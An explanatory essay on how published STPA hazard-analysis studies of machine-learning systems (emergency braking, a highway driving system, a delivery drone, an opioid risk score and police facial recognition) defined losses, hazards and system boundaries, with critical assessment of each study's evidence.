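# How published STPA studies of machine-learning systems defined losses and hazards

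## STPA and its terms: loss, hazard and system boundary

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that tries to identify how a system could cause harm before it does. Analysts start from the outcomes nobody wants, work back to the system states that lead to them, and then look for commands, given or withheld, that could put the system into those states. Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely, and researchers have also applied it to systems that contain machine learning, from automatic braking in cars to language-model agents. In the first step, analysts name the losses, the hazards and the system boundary, and they are unlikely to find later a danger they leave out here.

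### Control as well as failure

STPA is based on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen. She proposed the model, now known as STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and built it on systems theory. Her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* explained STPA as the model's hazard analysis method, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its four steps in a practical handbook.

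Older methods such as fault tree analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. Analysts estimate how likely each part is to break and combine the probabilities. This works for valves and relays, which wear out, but much less well for software, which can cause a disaster while doing exactly what its programmers wrote. Leveson and Thomas give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines on touchdown. The landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, from April 2026, describes a similar pattern in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as its designers intended.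 This trapped gas in the system, and the pressure burst the reactor.

In STAMP, accidents of this kind come from inadequate control, which means that someone or something failed to keep the system within certain constraints. Broken parts are still one of several causes.

STPA's advantage over older methods is less settled than its inventors' tone suggests. Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found, and many others. But Leveson conceded in 2026 that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the standard method in the process industry. In the best of them, at a fertilizer plant, an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size found the problem in less than half the time. This is a good result, but it comes from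 a single plant with conventional controls.

### The four steps, on a power interlock

*Engineering a Safer World* contains an example small enough to illustrate every step of STPA. The book divides STPA into two main steps, but the example also fits the later four-step version. In the example, a door covers a high-energy source. A human operator opens and closes the door by hand, and an automatic controller turns the power off when the door opens and on again when it closes.

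The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is a person's exposure to the energy source. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the source must be off whenever the door is not completely closed. The constraint uses "not completely closed" because "open" would leave out the case in which the controller has no information about the door's position.

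In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram in which control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and a process model, its internal representation of what it controls. The interlock's controller can send two commands, power on and power off, and receives the door's position from a sensor. Its process model has two variables: the power (on, off or unknown) and the door (fully closed, at least partly open, or unknown). An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent, not that it will be carried out.

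The third step goes through the commands one by one and asks when each would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for that to happen, and they form the columns of the usual table. For the interlock it looks like this:

| Command | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
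|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | Door opens, power stays on | Not hazardous | Controller waits too long after the door opens | Not applicable |
| Power on | Not hazardous | Power comes on while the door is open | Power comes on before the door has fully closed | Not applicable |

The last column applies only to commands that have a duration, such as braking. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, with subtypes for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Each entry needs its context, because switching the power on is the controller's ordinary job and is unsafe only when the door is open. The table omits cutting the power while the door is shut, which would inconvenience the operator but endanger nobody.

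The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. In the first entry, the door opens and the power stays on. The requirement may never have reached the programmers, or the sensor may have failed, so that the process model still showed the door as closed. The controller may also have sent the right command and the switch did not respond. Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at a list of single causes such as "sensor failure", because a list does not show how several causes combine.

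### Loss, boundary and hazard

In the handbook's definition, a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". Losses include death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation, leaked information and anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable. Analysts can list the losses by asking who has a stake in the system, what each stakeholder values, and what it would mean to lose it. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, so "human error" is not a loss.

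The definition is broad enough that a system can also cause a loss by failing to do its job. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, uses the example of a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers. The losses include unrelieved pain as well as the patient's death or serious injury, so the hazards include both an opioid under-dose and an overdose. Making the pump dispense less readily would reduce the overdose hazard but increase the under-dose hazard.

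The system boundary separates the system from its environment. Leveson and Thomas point out that a system is an abstraction, so analysts may draw the line where they like; the most useful place is around the parts over which the designers have some control. A hazard is then a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when the environment is at its worst. *Engineering a Safer World* puts the relation in one line:

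Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

Suppose a chemical plant could release toxic gas while the wind blows towards a nearby town. The loss would be the deaths of residents. The plant's engineers control neither the wind nor the town, so both lie outside the system boundary, and the hazard is the release. A release is still a hazard on a day when the wind blows out to sea and no one is harmed, because the definition assumes the worst weather. Analysts therefore don't have to argue about how likely that weather is, and they can't dismiss the hazard because the wind is usually favourable.

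If the boundary moves, the hazards change with it. Include the local authority, and houses built too close to the plant become something the system can prevent through zoning. The book's neatest case is an automatic door. Wherever it is installed, it must not close on somebody. In a building it must also let people out of a fire, so it should open whenever anyone asks. On a train that same behaviour would be deadly between stations. Nobody could find the train's hazards by studying the door alone, however closely, and for that reason Leveson insists on working from the whole system down to its parts. (The point becomes awkward for an AI product sold for use anywhere.)

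Analysts may still draw the system boundary around one component, and the wording of the hazards usually shows this. For air traffic control as a whole, one hazard is that controlled aircraft violate minimum separation. For TCAS, the collision-avoidance device on board an aircraft, the corresponding hazard is that TCAS "causes or contributes to" a near collision. Pilots and ground controllers, who are outside the device's boundary, are also responsible for the outcome.

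### What makes a well-stated hazard

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard and a box of tips against common mistakes. Put together, they come to six tests.

1. A hazard is a state or condition of the whole system. "Hydraulic leak", "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" fail, since they are component failures or causes of hazards. The later steps of the analysis exist to find these, and naming them at the start makes it easy to overlook others.
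2. Designers and operators can control or manage it from inside the boundary. Bad weather is no hazard for an aircraft in this sense, whereas harm to the aircraft from bad weather is.
3. In some worst-case environment it will lead to a loss, and the analysts record which one.
4. It is a state to prevent, and not one the system needs in order to work. An aircraft in flight could crash, but an aircraft that never flies is useless. The hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation.
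5. The wording says what is wrong. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" only repeats the question, so the handbook advises against words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental".
6. The list is short, usually no more than seven to ten. Analysts who have more can group them and add sub-hazards later.

These six tests mostly check form, so a list can pass them all and still omit a hazard that later kills someone. *Engineering a Safer World* says that no tool exists for finding hazards. Finding them takes knowledge of the field and a good deal of judgement, and the right set is whatever the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. The early examples did not always meet the later standard. In the book's analysis of a robot that services the Space Shuttle's thermal tiles, damage to the robot is listed as both a loss and a hazard. Its analysis of NASA's management has a single hazard, "poor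 engineering and management decision making leading to a loss", which names a cause but no system state. Failing a test still matters if it narrows what the later steps can find.

### When the controller is learned

Machine learning makes it harder to get a system's process models, a step of STPA that used to be easy. For a system that already exists, *Engineering a Safer World* expects analysts to get these models from the functional design and its documentation. They could do this for the interlock, whose process model has two variables with three values each.

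Suppose the designers replaced the interlock's controller with a neural network that uses camera images of the door to switch the power. The loss, the hazard and the table of unsafe control actions would stay the same. But a network consists of many numerical weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs were correct often enough. Whatever detects a fully closed door is spread over many unlabelled weights, and it may respond to the door's shadow as much as to the door. An analyst can write down that the network might treat an open door as closed, but has no document that shows when this would happen.

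Opacity here means that developers cannot tell by inspecting a trained model what it has learned or why it gives a particular output. Opacity also makes its behaviour harder to predict. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict even for the people who build them.

STPA has always covered human controllers, whose inner workings can't be inspected directly. Leveson and Thomas treat a pilot's mental model as a process model and a pilot's training and procedures as a control algorithm, and they build scenarios from both. A controller's opacity therefore does not rule out STPA. But investigators have much less information about a learned controller than about a person. They can ask operators what they thought was happening, check the answers against the operators' training and written instructions,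 and draw on experience of how people get confused. The difference shows most clearly in the newer version of STPA's fourth step, which Thomas (2024) presented in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. One of its four classes of scenario covers a controller that receives correct information but still issues an unsafe command. The analyst must then ask why the controller would make that decision, which nobody can answer by inspecting a neural network.

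Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, applied STPA to a simulated delivery drone whose controller they trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical reward. They left the first step of STPA unchanged. Their four losses range from death or injury to a failed mission, and their hazards are familiar ones, such as the drone violating its minimum separation from obstacles. The second step was difficult because the control logic was distributed across the network and they could not isolate the decision behind any one action. They instead divided the mission into phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing) and looked for loss scenarios by experiment, with sensor noise, motor lag and wind of up to 40 miles an hour. Such tests can show that unsafe behaviour is associated with certain conditions but do not explain it, and Senczyszyn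 and colleagues claim no guarantee for arbitrary networks.

A survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most studies covered only the system in operation, although a failure may originate in the model's architecture, training or data collection. Analysts who draw the system boundary around the finished product leave those causes outside it.

Four questions can therefore be put to any study that applies STPA to machine learning:

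- Where did the analysts draw the boundary, and on which side of it are the training data, the developers and the users?
- Which losses did they name, whose losses are they, and does the system's failure to help count as one?
- Do the hazards pass the six tests, or are some of them causes, model errors or losses under another name?
- What did the analysts do about a controller they could not read: model it as a single box, open up the training process, test it from outside, or leave the matter alone?

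## Automatic emergency braking and other vehicles with learned perception

Most of the early STPA studies of machine learning were about vehicles or robots. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed them in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) and found little attention to training and data. Their search returned 144 papers, which they cut to 59 and then to 31. Their table lists 11 papers on road vehicles, six on robots, five on ships, one on an aerial drone, one on an underwater vehicle and seven on other systems. Their text cites 13 papers on road vehicles, so the categories are a little loose. In 29 of the 31 papers, the analysts modelled only the system in operation, while in the other two they also modelled how developers built it.

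Car makers have a particular reason to use STPA. Ahlbrecht notes in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that ISO 21448, a standard on dangers that arise in automated driving when nothing has broken, suggests STPA as a suitable technique.

Not all of the 31 papers analysed a learned model. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, studied emergency braking in a car that needs no human driver. Their control structure contains a braking controller, brakes, sensors and a state estimator, none of which they treated as a learned model. They assumed that the controller would have the predicted paths of nearby objects. In many cars a neural network would help make those predictions, so the assumption leaves the part that is hardest to analyse outside the system boundary. They discuss perception only near the end of the analysis, where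 one cause they give is a fault in image processing that might stop the controller from recognising that an object is too close.

### Three mishaps that belong to the car

In their own case study, Qi and colleagues analysed an emergency braking system in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning determines when to brake. They defined three losses, which they called "mishaps": damage to the vehicle, damage to assets around it, and injury to people.

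Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, defines similar losses in a teaching example for cars, with one for death or serious injury and another for damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it. Sharma and colleagues listed collisions with mobile objects, collisions with immobile objects, and injuries to passengers without a collision. These are events rather than things of value, but the people and property at stake are the same. As with the power interlock, none of the three lists would change if the controller were a few written rules instead of a neural network.

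Analysts can reuse the list of losses from conventional cars unless a learned controller makes a new kind of loss possible, and it is hard to think of one for a device that can only brake. The model's developers did not write the list, so analysts can also use it as an independent check on what the developers trained the model to avoid.

The braking agent in the case study comes from Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained and tested it in simulation. A car approached at 10 to 60 km/h, and a pedestrian either crossed the road or stayed put. Every tenth of a second the agent chose between no braking and three strengths of braking, the strongest of which slowed the car at 9.8 m/s². Training pushed it towards the highest total reward. With the published weights filled in, the reward at each step was:

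reward = −(0.001·d² + 0.1)·Δv − (0.01·v² + 100)·c

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road in metres, Δv is the speed the car lost in that step, v is its current speed in metres per second, and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The first part discourages braking while the pedestrian is still far away, and the second penalises a collision.

Chae and colleagues counted a collision whenever the car came within three metres of a crossing pedestrian. In STPA's terms that is a hazard, a violation of minimum separation, and penalising it is stricter than penalising only contact. Otherwise, the reward covers less than the three mishaps. It has no separate term for passengers hurt by hard braking, which Sharma and colleagues treated as a hazard of its own (occupants exposed to g-forces above a safe threshold), and no term for a car behind that might run into a vehicle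 braking suddenly. The collision penalty includes speed because a faster impact does more harm, but the weights give speed little effect. The penalty is 102.8 points for a collision at 60 km/h and 100.1 for one at 10 km/h.

An analyst can find all of this without understanding the network, because people wrote the reward function. Test results alone would not show it. Chae and colleagues ran 10,000 trials at each of several time-to-collision values, and the agent avoided every collision when the value was above 1.5 seconds. They attributed the remaining collisions to cars going too fast to stop even under full braking.

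### DeepSTPA's two additions

Qi and colleagues' extended method, DeepSTPA, first widens the system boundary. A conventional control structure for emergency braking shows only the car on the road. DeepSTPA adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. In a training loop, for example, the developers can be the controllers of the model, choosing the examples and the reward and using test results as feedback. Analysts can then also look for unsafe control actions among the developers' choices.

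The braking agent's training shows why such a loop is worth drawing. Collisions were rare in training, so the store of past experience the network learned from contained few of them, and learning was unstable. Chae and colleagues therefore added a second store, the "trauma memory", which held up to 1,000 steps associated with collisions. Each round of training drew ten examples from it and 32 from the ordinary store. The agent's total reward settled after about 2,000 episodes with the trauma memory but kept fluctuating without it. "Developers do not supply enough collision examples during training" would be a valid unsafe control action, but a diagram that shows only the car on the road can't include it because the developers aren't in the diagram.

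The second addition deals with the opacity of neural networks. A network has layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. Conventional STPA would usually draw the whole network as one controller, but DeepSTPA draws each layer as a separate element of the control structure. Analysts can then write an unsafe control action for a single layer and look for its causes there.

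In the braking case, Qi and colleagues listed five unsafe control actions and credited conventional STPA with only one of them. They then gave four causal scenarios and four safety requirements. Their baseline was an STPA of emergency braking from *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021), which assessed the four hazard-analysis methods using a model of how people come to accept new technology.

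Four extra findings out of five are weak evidence of a large gain. The method's inventors chose the examples, and in their comparison table they rated the two methods with words such as "partially" and "comprehensively" instead of counting hazards. Some gain was also certain in advance, because a larger diagram has more control actions, and each can go wrong in several ways. A better measure would be how many of the extra findings led developers to fix something they would otherwise have missed.

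### Locating a failure and explaining it

Qi and colleagues attribute one of the five unsafe control actions to a convolutional layer, which scans an image for local patterns such as edges. The network that Chae and colleagues trained has no such layer and receives no camera images. Its 15 inputs are the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position in two dimensions at each of the last five time steps. It has five fully connected hidden layers and outputs four values, one for each braking option. Qi and colleagues may have had in mind a larger system in which camera perception feeds the braking agent. Even so, the mismatch shows that an analyst can write a plausible sentence about a layer from general knowledge of neural networks, without looking at the network itself.

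Even if the layer existed, writing that it fails to pick out a pedestrian's features would only locate the failure. The analyst would still need to establish which pedestrians the system misses, in what light, and what in the training made it miss them. For a conventional part, locating the failure often also explains what went wrong. When a door sensor fails, for example, engineers know what it was supposed to do because someone specified its function. A given layer has no such specification, and because training adjusts the layers together, the fault may not even belong to the layer where it appears.

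STPA's four types of unsafe control action are also hard to apply to a neural network layer. A braking controller can withhold a command or send it late, but a layer produces numbers for every input it receives, so it is unclear what "not given" would mean for it.

Naming a layer through STPA still has some use, because it gives engineers a hypothesis to test. They could change the layer, retrain the network and see whether it still misses the same pedestrians. The explanation would then come from the experiment rather than from STPA. Qi and colleagues made the stronger claim of finding root causes.

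Sharma and colleagues' study is also evidence against adding detail for its own sake. After several revisions of their control loop, they concluded that a further level of detail "would not add value to the analysis". They had drafted twelve scenarios but kept only the basic ones, because the causes began to repeat after the first three. Their controller was conventional, so this doesn't refute DeepSTPA, but it does suggest that analysts who split one box into ten should be able to show what the extra boxes contributed.

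### A highway driving system in 2025

Other researchers have applied STPA to learned driving systems. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an STPA-based way to derive safety requirements for learned perception, and a framework that models the whole system around a deep neural network. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) takes DeepSTPA's approach further by extending the analysis to the model's whole life and its internal parts. It cites the 2023 survey but compares its method only with conventional STPA and older techniques, so it does not test DeepSTPA.

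Their case is a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on the highway and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. They named four losses:

- bodily injury to the driver, passengers or other road users
- damage to the car itself from a collision
- traffic violations and disruption, including congestion
- erosion of users' trust through inadequate or unpredictable performance

The third loss also makes excessive caution a safety matter. A car that crawls along a clear highway injures nobody but holds up the traffic behind it. The list leaves out damage to other people's vehicles and property, which Qi and colleagues had included. Two of the losses also include their causes, which the handbook advises against.

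Kou and colleagues linked six hazards to these losses:

| Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|
| Car does not keep its correct position in the lane | All four |
| Car does not keep a safe distance from other road users | Injury, damage, trust |
| Car follows an unreasonable trajectory | Traffic, trust |
| Car operates outside the conditions it was designed for | All four |
| Car does not respond correctly to traffic signals | All four |
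| Control does not pass safely to the driver when the system degrades | Injury, damage, trust |

The first, second and fourth hazards are recognisable states of the car, although "safe distance" still needs a number. "Unreasonable trajectory" is too vague to identify what is wrong, and the losses linked to it oddly leave out injury. Injury should be included because, in a worst-case environment, another car would be in the way. The hazard about traffic signals is also strange for a highway. Kou and colleagues describe the list as the hazards of an "urban" system, and they may have carried it over from one. None of the six hazards refers to machine learning, and all of them would apply to a car running on hand-written rules.

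Machine learning first appears in the analysis in the unsafe control actions. Kou and colleagues give 14 examples, and 11 of them occur before the car is on the road. When developers design the training scenarios, they may leave out cars weaving across each other at highway ramps, or the sudden change of light at a tunnel entrance. In training, they may give so much weight to efficient cruising that merging becomes less safe. During verification, the software that checks trajectories may miss a conflict in dense traffic. Kou and colleagues write that conventional STPA, with its focus on operation, would have missed most of these. That is plausible, but they selected the 14 to illustrate the point and did not run a conventional analysis for comparison.

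The paper also claims to decompose the "black box" by dividing the driving model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. This division is possible because the model has a modular design, in which developers train the parts together but keep explicit interfaces between them. Engineers can therefore inspect what passes from one module to the next. A single network that runs from the sensors straight to the steering would have no such interfaces. Even in the modular design, each module is still a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

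The causes they propose are therefore of mixed value. For a perception module that misses small debris on the road, they suggest too few examples in the training data, poor labelling, or an architecture that is bad at extracting the features of small moving targets. Developers can check the data for the first two. The third, like DeepSTPA's layer, only restates the failure in terms of the part that failed.

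Kou and colleagues add a safeguard that does not require anyone to understand the model. While the car drives, separate monitors check its motion, perception quality and planned trajectory. Depending on what they detect, the system can reduce its performance, escalate to another function, shut down or ask the driver to take over. The study is purely analytical and includes no test of a trained model or the monitors.

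### Minimum distance as a hazard, and as a test

Almost every kind of vehicle has the hazard of coming too close to something. Sharma and colleagues defined it as a car not keeping a minimum safe distance from a mobile object ahead. For autonomous ships, *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* lists two versions, in which another vessel or a static obstacle enters the ship's "safety domain". This wording is slightly off, because the ship's designers control only their own ship's movements. The delivery drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues studied had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

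This hazard meets the handbook's tests, and it is also useful when the controller is opaque, because an observer can measure distance without knowing what happens inside the network. In the wind tests that Senczyszyn and colleagues ran, the drone got past an obstacle in every run in still air and in a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. An operator can use these results to decide when to keep the drone on the ground, which would not be possible with a statement about a layer of the network.

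Senczyszyn and colleagues did not apply their own definition of the hazard when they judged the drone, however. With a single tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs but also violated the minimum separation. They did not treat this as a loss scenario, and they judged the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its basic training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Under STPA's definition, the hazard had already occurred, and whether the drone hit the tree depended on circumstances. Twenty runs are also very few, since a drone that crashed on one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. Senczyszyn and colleagues did respond to the close passes by adding a penalty for them to the reward, and they added stronger wind to the training, but they left the results for a later paper.

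## A risk score for prescription drug abuse

The models in the vehicle studies controlled braking or steering directly. Other models only advise people, such as doctors or police officers, and can cause harm only through those people's decisions. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to two advisory systems, one that scores a patient's risk of abusing prescription drugs and one that recognizes faces for criminal investigations. They wanted to know whether STPA could find social and ethical harms, such as discrimination, as well as deaths and injuries.

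### Who uses the score

US states run prescription drug monitoring programmes to reduce addiction, misuse and overdose deaths. In most of them, doctors and pharmacists must check a patient's risk score when they write or fill prescriptions for certain drugs, including opioids. Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of the 51 programmes, counting the District of Columbia's, relied on a machine-learning score, and that five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to use one. Many of these organisations use the same vendor's product.

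*System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) contains an earlier version of the case study. It lists the model's inputs, which include a patient's prescriptions, diagnoses, arrest history, choice of doctor and pharmacy, method of payment and prescriptions for pets. The programme also tracks doctors by their patients' average score and the amount of opioids they prescribe. Doctors who cross a threshold receive a warning letter, and the programme may later report them to law enforcement if state law requires it.

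The programme in the study is hypothetical. The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert had no access to a real scoring model or its data. They worked from state manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and research that had rebuilt similar models. The first version took them two weeks.

### Two control loops out of seven

Jatho and colleagues drew the system boundary widely. Their control structure includes the scoring model, the patients, doctors and pharmacists it affects, and the team that develops it. The model is a controller because its score influences what doctors and pharmacists do, and the developers control the model. Few earlier studies had included the developers. Jatho and colleagues identified seven main control loops but analysed only two, patient care and the developers' decisions about data.

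While listing losses, they also considered whether the score could end up being used in ways nobody had planned, in background checks, credit decisions or hiring. In the 2022 version, Jatho and colleagues advised analysts to look for such uses and to warn that each needs its own STPA.

### Social harms as losses

The team's first list had about 30 losses, many of them based on a taxonomy of algorithmic harms by Renee Shelby and colleagues. They reduced it to five:

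1. Death, injury or disability, including untreated pain.
2. Disparity of benefit or harm. Some groups may get less treatment, have a harder time at the pharmacy, or find that doctors assume they are seeking drugs.
3. Social or economic injury, such as a damaged reputation, harm to a patient's job or family, or a violation of privacy.
4. Damage to the quality of healthcare, including patients whose doctors abandon them and doctors who lose the freedom to use their clinical judgement.
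5. Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, which covers patients driven to illegal drugs and increased scrutiny from law enforcement.

Only the first loss would be familiar to an engineer who works on brakes. The paper's main contribution is to treat the other four as losses too, which STPA's definition of a loss already allows. Once discrimination is listed as a loss, analysts have to look for the states that lead to it, the decisions that cause those states, and requirements that would prevent them. A requirement about which data to use gives a developer something specific to do, which "be fair" does not, and anyone who wonders why the requirement exists can trace it back to a loss.

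Jatho and colleagues contrast this with fairness metrics, which compare a model's results across groups. Such a metric would not reveal that doctors were turning away patients with high scores to protect their own ratings. In *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics*, Cody, Freeman and Beling (2024) similarly argue that ethical assessments should start from losses and cover the systems and procedures around a model. They propose turning the results into requirements that engineers can test. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) continues this line of work. It considers consequences for society as well as individuals and proposes using language models to support the analysis.

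### Testing the eleven hazards

The hazards are less convincing than the losses. The table below lists all eleven hazards, the number of losses that Jatho and colleagues linked to each, and how well each meets the handbook's tests.

| Hazard | Linked losses (of 5) | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over-prescribing | 2 | An action by a doctor, though easy to restate as a condition of the patient's treatment |
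| Under-prescribing | 3 | The same |
| Inappropriately high score | 4 | Output of one component; "inappropriately" is vague |
| Inappropriately low score | 2 | The same |
| Leaked score | 5 | None |
| Problematic or biased data | 2 | A cause; "problematic" is vague |
| Abandonment | 4 | Also on the list of losses |
| Patient does not get the most effective treatment | 4 | None |
| Patient gives up on the medical system | 3 | Only partly within the designers' control |
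| Excessive false positives | 4 | A model error that overlaps with a high score |
| Excessive false negatives | 2 | A model error that overlaps with a low score |

Mixing causes with hazards also made the links to losses inconsistent. Biased data could produce an inappropriately high score, so it can lead to any loss that such a score can. But the team linked the high score to four losses and the biased data to only two.

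No hazard describes unequal treatment, which is a more serious gap in a study of ethical harm. The second loss is disparity, but the closest hazard is biased data, which is only one possible cause of disparity. Accurate data could also cause it. The team noted that the method of payment affects the score, so poorer patients may get higher scores. A better hazard would be that patients from different groups with the same medical need receive different treatment.

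The leaked-score hazard is well formed and is the only one linked to all five losses. But it appears in none of the 13 unsafe control actions the team identified, presumably because the commands that could cause a leak belong to the five control loops the team set aside.

### From untreated pain to a safety constraint

In the patient-care loop, the team analysed a single control action, giving the risk score. If no score arrives, it defaults to zero, and a patient who is prone to addiction looks safe. A score can also be too low or too high, and even giving one at all may lead a doctor to abandon the patient. The entry for a score that is too high yields this chain:

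- Loss: the patient has untreated pain, which falls under the first of the five losses.
- Hazard: the doctor prescribes too little.
- Unsafe control action: the model gives the patient too high a score.
- Safety constraint: the model must not give a high score to a patient whose use of the drug is medically appropriate.

Jatho and colleagues supply the first three links. They call the completed table a "ready made list" of requirements but don't write out the constraints. The constraint above follows Thomas's template, "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E".

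No model with the error rates they report could satisfy it. They cite research by Angela Kilby, who used the same kinds of data as the most common scores. Only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were true positives, and those true positives made up 37% of all the patients the score was meant to find. These figures imply that about three patients in a thousand needed the intervention. Patients in the top 1% were therefore 37 times as likely as average to need it, but most of them did not.

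A more realistic constraint would apply to the doctor, who must not withdraw treatment because of the score alone. But the programme also monitors doctors, which gives them a reason to ignore such a rule. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a hypothetical patient whose doctor comes under federal investigation because of the programme's data and stops the patient's medication. Other doctors refuse to prescribe it, and within a week the patient is bedridden and having suicidal thoughts. Preventing this would also require a constraint on how the programme rates doctors, and an analysis of the model alone would miss both that constraint and the one on withdrawing treatment.

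### What the score is meant to reduce

In STPA's first step, analysts have to state what the system is for, and here Jatho and colleagues found a mismatch. Many people called for these scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the model's objective is to minimise drug diversion, which means the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Patients who can't get a prescription may turn to more dangerous illegal drugs, so deaths could rise even as diversion falls.

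This finding could be important, but the evidence for it is weak. The team had to infer the model's objective without seeing the model, and the state manuals they cite describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which suggests a different objective. They also point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. Many other things could explain these trends, and in 2022 the team had written only that the statistics did not refute their idea.

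They acknowledge that earlier researchers had already identified the mismatch, but argue that using STPA revealed it immediately, whereas the earlier work took substantial effort. The comparison is unfair because the team had prepared by reading research on these scores.

### A model the team could not open

The vendor's secrecy added to the usual opacity of a trained model, and disclosure would have removed only the secrecy.

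Jatho and colleagues drew the trained model as a single box and studied the developers' decisions. They did not test the model. The control actions in their data loop are defining the problem, setting the objective, selecting datasets and features, and normalising the data. They had to adapt the four types of unsafe control action to these decisions. Timing was not useful, and they replaced duration with quantity, which covers selecting too many features or too few.

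This shows developers where problems could arise, but not what those problems would be. For example, the table links the selection of datasets to every hazard except the leaked score, but gives no context. An analyst can learn from this that the choice of data matters, but not which data would make a score too high, or for which patients.

### Facial recognition in criminal investigations

The second case study examines a system that police use to compare a photograph of a suspect with a large database of faces. By 2016, more than 3,200 state and local agencies in the US had reported using such systems. The team was similar but had no sociologist, and again it had no access to the version that police use.

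The control structure covers both the police who use the algorithm and the developers who build it. The team analysed only the developers' side, in three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and deployment with later audits. Investigators are therefore inside the system boundary, but the team did not analyse their decisions separately.

The study defines nine losses. Four affect society: loss of justice, of public resources, of opportunity for a whole population or group, and of privacy. The other five affect individuals, who may lose their life or safety, opportunities, time and money, confidence in the justice system, or privacy and autonomy. Listing society's losses separately allows the study to include harms with no single victim, such as living in a surveillance state. Loss of justice covers missed convictions as well as wrongful ones, so failure to help also counts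 as a loss.

The list has 21 hazards, more than twice the handbook's usual maximum, although Jatho and colleagues warn against unnecessary detail. "Wrongful warrant issuance" is a reasonable hazard, but "operator error / training deficiency" and "mislabeled photos" are causes. The list does include different performance between demographic groups, which the drug-score list lacks.

The analysis again treats the trained model as a single box, and it lists 32 unsafe control actions on the developers' side. Some of these lead to circular requirements. For example, if developers fail to define measures of success that consider social and ethical impacts, investigators may trust a match too much, and the police may arrest someone who merely looks like the suspect. The resulting requirement is to consider social and ethical impacts, which was already the purpose of the analysis. The entry on database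 updates is more useful. Photographs stop matching ageing faces if updates are too rare, but updating too often creates more chances for tampering and mislabelling. Developers can weigh both risks when they set an update schedule, without understanding the network.

For their next case, Jatho and colleagues planned to study another single-task system, one that uses a large language model to moderate social media.

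### Who decides what counts as a loss

Ethical losses are more open to dispute than losses such as a car crash. The five losses listed for the drug score include increased scrutiny from law enforcement, which a drug investigator might see as the purpose of the programme. The list omits drug diversion, which the model supposedly exists to reduce. A different team could have listed different losses and found different hazards.

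Defenders of STPA can reply that, under the handbook's rules, stakeholders must name the losses before any analysis begins, and analysts should record any they deliberately exclude. Stakeholders don't need to agree on every item, because a loss qualifies if any one of them finds it unacceptable. The investigator could add diversion to the list and the patient could keep police scrutiny on it, and both would see the conflict before developers had built anything.

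This answers the objection for the list of losses, but stakeholders still disagree when two losses conflict. For a given model, raising the threshold for calling patients high-risk would leave fewer of them in untreated pain but miss more who are in danger of an overdose. The handbook allows stakeholders to rank losses, but they disagree about the ranking.

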